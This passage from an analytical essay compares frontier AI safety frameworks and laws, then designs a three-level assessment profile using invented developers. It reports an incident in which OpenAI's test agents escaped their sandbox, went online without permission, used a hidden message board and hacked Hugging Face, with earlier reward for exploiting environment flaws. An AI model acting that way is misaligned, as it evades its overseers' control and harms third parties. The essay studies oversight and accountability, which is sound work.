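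These reports must cover an unreleased model if staff use it internally and Anthropic determines that it could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. The policy does not make biological capability a separate reason to include an internal model, and it does not require an entry for a model that Anthropic only stores, though a full inventory of retained options would need both the biological criterion and the entries for stored models.

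Anthropic's recommendations on insiders go further than anything in OpenAI's framework. They appear in the automated-research row, where a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must take into account that internal tools have fewer restrictions than public products and that an insider might modify a model without permission. Anthropic thinks making this argument would probably require an internal usage policy, divisions between teams, and monitoring or controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

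In May 2025 Anthropic had moved in the other direction and excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. It reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing its refusals than through theft. It judged that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly changed the risk. The two positions are consistent if a corrupt employee matters little when harm requires many users, but a single corrupt executive may be enough once a model can do the work of a large research team.

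The recommended controls would be valuable to an assessor because they would restrict an honest chief executive as much as a dishonest one, so the assessor would not have to judge anyone's intent. However, Anthropic has not committed to them, and its own plan for insiders relies mainly on logs of its AI development. The logs might reveal misuse by the chief executive, who is also one of the two people who approve the company's risk findings. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member must be among the recipients if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

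### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might reason well enough to undermine human control. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds below the critical levels, so it has time to prepare. Internal safety councils approve the response, which can include tighter security for the model weights and a safety case before release.

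Most of these levels measure technical capability, but one of the AI research levels resembles Anthropic's usage threshold because it applies when people have already used a model to speed up AI progress substantially. On human control, the framework considers whether a model can evade oversight, which is easier to test than whether it would. Google DeepMind's manipulation level has no counterpart at OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025 because the harm did not fit its criteria.

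### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes banning training above a tenth of that amount. The amount of computation is a crude guide to danger, but regulators can apply a threshold based on it before anyone has tested the model.

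Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, each company defines its own systemic risk tiers, so two companies could comply with very different ones. Each company must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and may also include propensities or risk estimates. The Code also requires companies to protect against insiders, including models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work.

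California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, explain how they set their thresholds, and follow the framework. California does not set these thresholds, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

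SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but fall below the harms that OpenAI's tiers track. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that relates its practices to the Californian and European rules. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal computing thresholds, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

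California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage and use of a model as well as its release, so a company could not dismiss the danger of an unrestricted model on its servers just because no customer had access. The law is therefore closer to the third level than the company frameworks are. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these are the companies' own assessments, and the law does not require them to estimate how quickly they could turn a stored model to harmful use.

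Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

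These laws refer to intent in several ways, but none uses it to decide which tier applies. California law defines some harms by what a model did, including acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or theft if a person had committed them, so there is no need to establish the model's intent. A company that makes a misleading statement about its risks has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. The European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, so it does not need to prove a bad motive.

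An activity's purpose can also put it outside the law's scope. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Governments had reasons for these exclusions, since other bodies oversee their armed forces, but an assessor relying on these laws would learn least about the projects most likely to involve openly declared weaponisation-type work.

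The United States has relied on voluntary commitments at the federal level. Six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| Framework | Main trigger | Response | Who decides | Coverage of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability: High or Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until standards exist | Chief executive, on advice; board can reverse | Technical capability, with separate tests of propensity |
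| Anthropic | Capability or usage | A strong argument that the risk is contained | Chief executive and policy officer; sometimes board and trust | Technical capability, plus reliance on the model |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with early alerts | Tighter security and a safety case | Internal councils | Technical capability, plus use in AI research |
| EU Code of Practice | Computing power, then the company's own tiers | Safeguards matched to the tier | Company, under the Commission's supervision | Technical capability; propensity optional |
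| SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents | Company; the state enforces | Technical capability, with some coverage of storage and internal use |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Company; the state enforces | Similar to SB 53 |

### How well the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so most of the shortfall was common to the whole industry. The assessment found that companies generally failed to set quantitative limits on the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which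 they would pause development.

These grades apply to the policies as they stood before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's changes. They also measure documents more than behaviour. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 went further than a reader could have confidently predicted from its framework, and another company could score highly on promises it later broke.

The current texts still contain few numbers. Of OpenAI's six thresholds, only Critical for self-improvement has a numerical cut-off for what the model achieves. A model reaches it if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Of Anthropic's four thresholds, only automated research has such a cut-off. Both cut-offs concern AI research, where a company can measure its own output. The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on words such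 as "significantly" and "meaningful".

Developers reply that they cannot fix precise thresholds in advance. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will then be enough. Its experience with automated research supports this, because it has had to redefine that threshold, the only one with clear numbers, twice in five months. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the precaution did not depend on a confident answer about the threshold.

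The reply gives good reasons to revise tests as models change, but weaker reasons to let the company judge the results, because who applies a threshold matters more when the threshold is vague. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, the yearly outside review it commissions checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

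## Designing a framework that keeps the levels apart

No framework now in force covers all three levels, so anyone who wants to assess them together has to write new rules. They must decide early on whether to give a developer one overall rank or a separate rating on each level.

### A ladder or a profile

On a ladder, each level ranks above the one before it, and a developer's rank is the highest level it has reached. Technical capability might be the bottom rung, a retained option the middle and weaponisation-type work the top, because building an attack tool seems worse than being able to build one. In a profile, an assessor rates each level separately and doesn't combine the ratings.

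Two invented developers show why the choice matters. Alder has a leading hacking model and keeps an unrestricted copy on its servers for safety testing, but it has no attack project. Birch has a weak model and is building a tool to cut off a city's electricity. The ladder ranks Birch higher, although Birch's tool may never work and Alder could attack within a week. Swapping the top two rungs ranks Alder higher, although only Birch is preparing an attack. Birch doesn't fit on either ladder, because it is doing weaponisation-type work without the capability that the bottom rung requires.

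A ladder is attractive because each rank can have one response. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) value tiers partly because they force companies to decide in advance what they will do at each level of risk. A profile can keep this advantage if each of its levels has its own responses. Three possible ratings on each of three levels make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles, too many to write a rule for each. With separate responses for each level, the designer writes only 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and a developer follows the three that match its ratings.

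### Thresholds for capability and for risk

The designer also has to decide where one rating ends and the next begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two ways to set that boundary. A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a developer needs more safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

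Risk thresholds have the better foundation, because people ultimately care about harm and not test scores, but capability is much easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The rule-maker first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally works out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit.

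An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. The rule-maker decides that an AI model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion by no more than 1 percentage point. In the risk model, ten criminal gangs each attempt such an attack once a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. If all ten can use the model, it can add only about 0.1 percentage points to each gang's chance before the total reaches the limit:

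10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point.

The capability threshold is then the point at which the model doubles a gang's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If safeguards keep nine of the ten gangs from using the model, it can add one percentage point to the tenth gang's chance, ten times the increase allowed without safeguards. Finding a test score that corresponds to either threshold would be much harder than calculating these figures.

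The rule-maker considers the gangs' intentions when setting the capability threshold, but not the developer's. An assessor can then apply the same threshold to every developer without guessing what any of them wants.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions for now, not determine them, because past incidents provide little data for estimating risk and companies have a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor estimates the whole risk. The acceptable level of risk is also a value judgement, and regulators differ enormously on it. A survey of various industries and countries found that limits on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

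Many industries use two risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A framework for AI could use a middle rating in the same way, so that developers start preparing before a model reaches the top rating.

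### How sure an assessor needs to be

Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a threshold is of limited use without a rule for doubtful cases. Koessler and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. A standard rule from decision theory expresses this trade-off as a number.

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, C the cost of needless safeguards and L the loss from a missed danger. Adding safeguards wastes C if the model is harmless, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × C. Leaving them off costs L if the model is dangerous, so the expected loss is p × L. An assessor should require safeguards when the second amount is larger:

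p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If L is 19 times C, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. The model that passed its test in the earlier example still had a 5.3% chance of being over the threshold, so one pass is not enough to justify leaving the safeguards off. The decision is close, though. With C at $1 million, the expected cost is about $1 million without the safeguards and about $950,000 with them. A second, independent pass would have lowered the chance to about 1.2%, which is enough to justify leaving them off. If L were 99 times C, the cut-off would be 1%, and even two passes would not be enough.

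The rule assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only half of it, the cut-off would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, because the developer would bear the same burden for less protection. A model with a 7% chance of being dangerous would then fall below the cut-off, but the assessor should consider a stronger response, such as delaying its release, rather than doing nothing.

The rule's result also depends on who applies it. A company pays most of C, while the public suffers most of L. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, its L would be 1.9 times C, and it would add safeguards only above about 34%. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk, and this difference is a good reason to agree with them.

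Each response needs its own probability cut-off. A day's inspection costs a developer far less than a halted project, so an assessor can reasonably order an inspection at a probability much too low to justify a halt.

### What a total hides

Some assessors of Iran's nuclear programme combine everything into one number. In April 2025, two months before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025) gave Iran 157 points out of 180, which it classed as "Extreme Danger". The total has six parts, each worth up to 30 points.

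| Part | February 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | 28 | 20 |
| Hostile rhetoric | 29 | 29 |
| Lack of transparency | 21 | 24 |
| Nuclear breakout | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitive nuclear capabilities | 22 | 27 |
| Beyond breakout: building a weapon | 21 | 27 |
| Total | 151 | 157 |

The total rose by only 6 points because an 8-point fall in the score for hostile actions offset much of a combined 14-point rise in three other parts. The fall came mainly from Israel's attacks on Iran's allies and air defences, which left Iran less able to carry out hostile actions. Albright and colleagues say that the Iranian leadership's intention to use military power had not changed. Meanwhile, Iran had more than doubled its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and evidence had emerged of work that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb.

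Very different countries could get the same total. A friendly, open country with the maximum score on all three nuclear parts would have 90 points. So would a country with no nuclear programme but the maximum score for hostile actions, hostile rhetoric and secrecy. Both would count as a "Moderate Danger", though only the first would have enrichment plants, which inspectors could do a lot about.

The scale has two other problems that a designer should avoid. Iran has had the maximum score for breakout since 2022, so this part can't register further progress. The parts also overlap, since new centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant are among the evidence for all three nuclear parts, and one development can therefore raise the total several times. Albright and colleagues publish every part with their reasons, so a careful reader can ignore the total. But readers of the 2007 intelligence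 estimate on Iran mostly remembered its opening clause, and a single number would be even easier to take out of context.

Multiplying the components of risk solves one of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists uses a common national security formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat includes both intent and capability. Under this formula, a hostile country without any relevant capability would pose no nuclear risk, which seems right.

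However, multiplication makes the result very sensitive to a guess about intent. If two assessors both rate a developer's capability at 0.9, but one puts the chance of hostile intent at 5% and the other at 50%, their products are 0.045 and 0.45, a tenfold difference. The Federation warns that the formula is a rough guide and not a literal equation, partly because attackers adapt to defences, so the factors aren't independent.

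### Whether intent should count

Albright and colleagues include hostility because they think a national security threat usually combines hostile intentions with capabilities. Someone could argue similarly for rating AI developers' intent, on the grounds that a developer's aims affect the risk, that a framework should rate whatever affects the risk, and that assessors can rate aims well enough to improve the result. If all three claims are true, the framework should rate intent.

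A developer's aims affect the risk that it will deliberately cause harm. They have much less effect on the risks of accidents, theft and misuse by customers, which existing frameworks mainly address.

It is less clear that a framework should rate everything that affects the risk, because a rating changes how people behave. If good intentions earned a developer lighter rules, every developer would claim to have them, whether or not it did. A company can also try to manipulate a capability test, but an evaluator can repeat the test.

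The claim that assessors can rate developers' aims well enough is the weakest of the three. Outsiders have to infer leaders' intent from evidence that can be explained in several ways, and their conclusions depend heavily on how suspicious they were to begin with. Adding such a rating could easily make an assessment worse, so the argument doesn't justify including one. Assessors still have to decide what to do with evidence about a developer's purpose.

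One option is to ignore the developer's intent. This works well for technical capability, because a model's purpose has no bearing on what it can do. It works badly for weaponisation-type work, because the assessor would have to treat a red team attacking its own company's systems the same as a covert team preparing a blackout. The rules would then be too strict for the red team or too lenient for the covert team.

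A second option is to judge conduct, for example by whether the developer declared the project and whether the project's scale fits its stated purpose. A patient wrongdoer could pass by declaring its project and keeping it small, but that would still be much safer than a large project hidden from the regulator.

The third option is to judge purpose directly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The treaty counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes, so a factory owner can't keep a large stockpile of nerve agent by calling it research.

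The treaty applies a different test to munitions and devices, which count as chemical weapons if they were specifically designed to cause death or other harm through the toxic properties of chemicals. This test has no exception for permitted purposes. An AI framework could make a similar distinction. Hazardous data and unrestricted models have many legitimate uses, so a developer could keep them if their type and quantity matched a permitted purpose. A tool built to shut down one city's electricity would be treated more like a munition, without that exception.

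Quantity is a weaker check for AI, because one copy of a model is enough for either research or an attack. An assessor would have to count other things, such as exploits that have no fix, rehearsals of the same attack, or people with access to the unrestricted copy.

An assessor should probably judge a developer's conduct and treat its stated purpose as a claim the developer has to support. A credible purpose could justify a lighter response to a project, but never a lower capability rating. Direct evidence of hostile intent, such as a written order to attack a city, would justify urgent action whatever the ratings. Evidence of good intent would not justify relaxing safeguards to the same degree. Because false rumours could harm an innocent developer under this approach, the assessor should demand documents or several independent witnesses before acting on a claim of hostile intent.

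### Foreseeability and the Hugging Face break-in

Another possible substitute for intent is foreseeability, or whether a developer should have expected the harm given what it knew. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it. OpenAI (2026) says the evaluation was meant to measure its models' hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the models were told to hack but not to leave the test.

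Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion if a foreign state had broken in on purpose. KQED also asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, how people would see that case. He replied that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", probably leading to an indictment or sanctions.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. In some training runs, models had received rewards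 after exploiting flaws in their environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The complaint also says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the case.

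In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak answer to the charge that the danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory has identified, but a better answer to the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless.

Foreseeability has a practical advantage over intent because much of the evidence is in dated records. An assessor can check when an alert arrived, who read it and what they did. The standard also covers deliberate harm, because people who plan an attack foresee it. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general objected to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products are safe. That wording is similarly broad, so it doesn't require deciding between incompetence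 and indifference.

But almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards, so the quality of a warning matters. OpenAI says in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". CBS News reports that California also cites warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks that OpenAI made over nearly a decade. Those warnings show that the company knew about the general danger, but nobody could have used them to decide which test to stop. The alert of 27 June is much better evidence because it concerned the company's own agents and came weeks before the break-in.

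Counting warnings against a company could also discourage its staff from writing them down. A framework can reduce this problem by judging how the developer responded to each warning. A developer that recorded an alert, paused the test and fixed the fault should get credit, even if the fault was serious. One that recorded nothing in a year of testing models with strong hacking abilities should face more questions.

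Foreseeability can't replace the three ratings, because selling any capable model makes some misuse foreseeable. An assessor should judge the developer by whether it took precautions that were worth their cost, the same comparison as in the cost rule. The assessor could list unresolved warnings beside the profile and require closer supervision of tests until the developer had dealt with those warnings.

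The assessor would also have to hear about the warnings in time. KQED reports that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses. Developers would need to report them for a framework that used foreseeability to work.

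### A profile of three developers

The example below applies these rules to Alder, Birch and a third invented developer, Cedar, which has a capable model and is reluctant to share its records. The cut-offs are also invented. The specified harm is a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, and the assessment date is 1 March 2027.

| Level | Evidence required | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
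| Technical capability | Tests with strong elicitation on a version without refusals | More than a 5% chance of being over the threshold | 1–5% | Less than 1% |
| Weaponisation-type work | Project records, interviews and a visit | Attack work that the developer hid or that exceeds its stated purpose | Declared attack work that fits its purpose | None found |
| Retained option | Lists of stored models and data, approval rules and contracts | Time to use under 30 days | 30–90 days | More than 90 days |

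*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises that thresholds should leave room for uncertainty, and these rules do so with two safety margins. For capability, the Medium rating starts at 1%, so a developer prepares safeguards well before the cost rule would require them. For the retained option, the assessor halves every estimate of time to use before rating it, because a determined team might find shortcuts.

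The framework needs a separate rule for missing evidence. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when data are limited. If the assessor can't get the evidence, the finding is "not established" and never Low. A developer that is unable to supply the evidence gets the Medium response until the next review, and the High response if it still can't supply it by then. A developer that refuses gets the High response immediately, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

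If a developer refuses to show its records, the assessor changes its response but not its finding. Concluding from the refusal that the developer must be building a weapon would repeat the mistake American officials made about Iraq. The developer also needs a safe way to comply, such as showing its records to a regulator that is legally required to keep them confidential.

| Developer | Level | Finding | Response | Review |
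|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Technical capability | High: 67% chance | Safeguards on all public versions; stronger protection of the weights | 1 June |
| Alder | Weaponisation-type work | Low: none found | No restrictions | 1 April |
| Alder | Retained option | High: 7 days, halved to 3.5 | Outside approval and logging for every use of the unrestricted copy | 1 April |
| Birch | Technical capability | Low: 0.5% chance | No extra safeguards | 1 June, or on any change of model |
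| Birch | Weaponisation-type work | High: a hidden attack tool | Suspend the project and lock away the tool | 15 March |
| Birch | Retained option | Medium: 120 days, halved to 60 | Give notice before obtaining a stronger model | 1 April |
| Cedar | Technical capability | High: 5.3% chance after one pass | Safeguards, at least until a second independent test | 1 April |
| Cedar | Weaponisation-type work | Not established: Cedar refused access | High response: suspend the projects it won't disclose | 15 March |
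| Cedar | Retained option | Not established: Cedar lost its storage records | Medium response: rebuild the list and give notice of new unrestricted copies | 1 April |

The strict controls on Alder do not imply that it has done anything wrong. Because Alder could prepare and carry out an attack between two monthly reviews, the response to its retained option relies on approval and logs instead of visits. If the assessor also learned that Alder's test models had gone online without permission in January and nobody had followed up, Alder would have an unresolved warning, and an outside supervisor would have to attend its next tests.

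Birch's retained option would have been rated Low at 120 days, but the margin halves that estimate and moves the rating to Medium. Birch would need most of those 120 days to get a better model. It already has the tool and might shorten the wait by downloading a better model, so a change of model has to trigger an immediate review.

Birch might also have an innocent explanation, such as that the city's electricity company hired it to test the network and asked for secrecy. The assessor can check this with the company. If the company confirms the contract and the tool does no more than the contract requires, the rating falls to Medium and the project can continue under supervision. The other two ratings stay the same, because the contract doesn't change Birch's model or its time to use.

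Cedar's capability rating is the most borderline. If its model passes a second independent test, the chance of danger falls to about 1.2%, which is a Medium rating. Cedar would still have to prepare safeguards but could stop applying them. Its other two ratings can't improve until it produces the records.

The assessor records the intent of all three developers as unknown, and none of the nine responses depends on intent. If the inspectors at Birch found an order from its executives to black out the city, they would pass it to the police without waiting for the next review.

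Every rating lapses on its review date and becomes "not established" unless the assessor renews it. A change of owner, a stolen copy of the model or a much better scaffold would be good reasons to bring that date forward. Caputo and colleagues want companies to classify their systems repeatedly, from before the main training run, when they can only forecast a model's abilities, until after release.

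This would take a lot of work, because a developer assessed for four harms would need twelve ratings, many renewed every month or two. Regulators may not have enough skilled staff. Caputo and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a promising place to start with numerical risk estimates, because organisations already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor harm there before it causes major harm.
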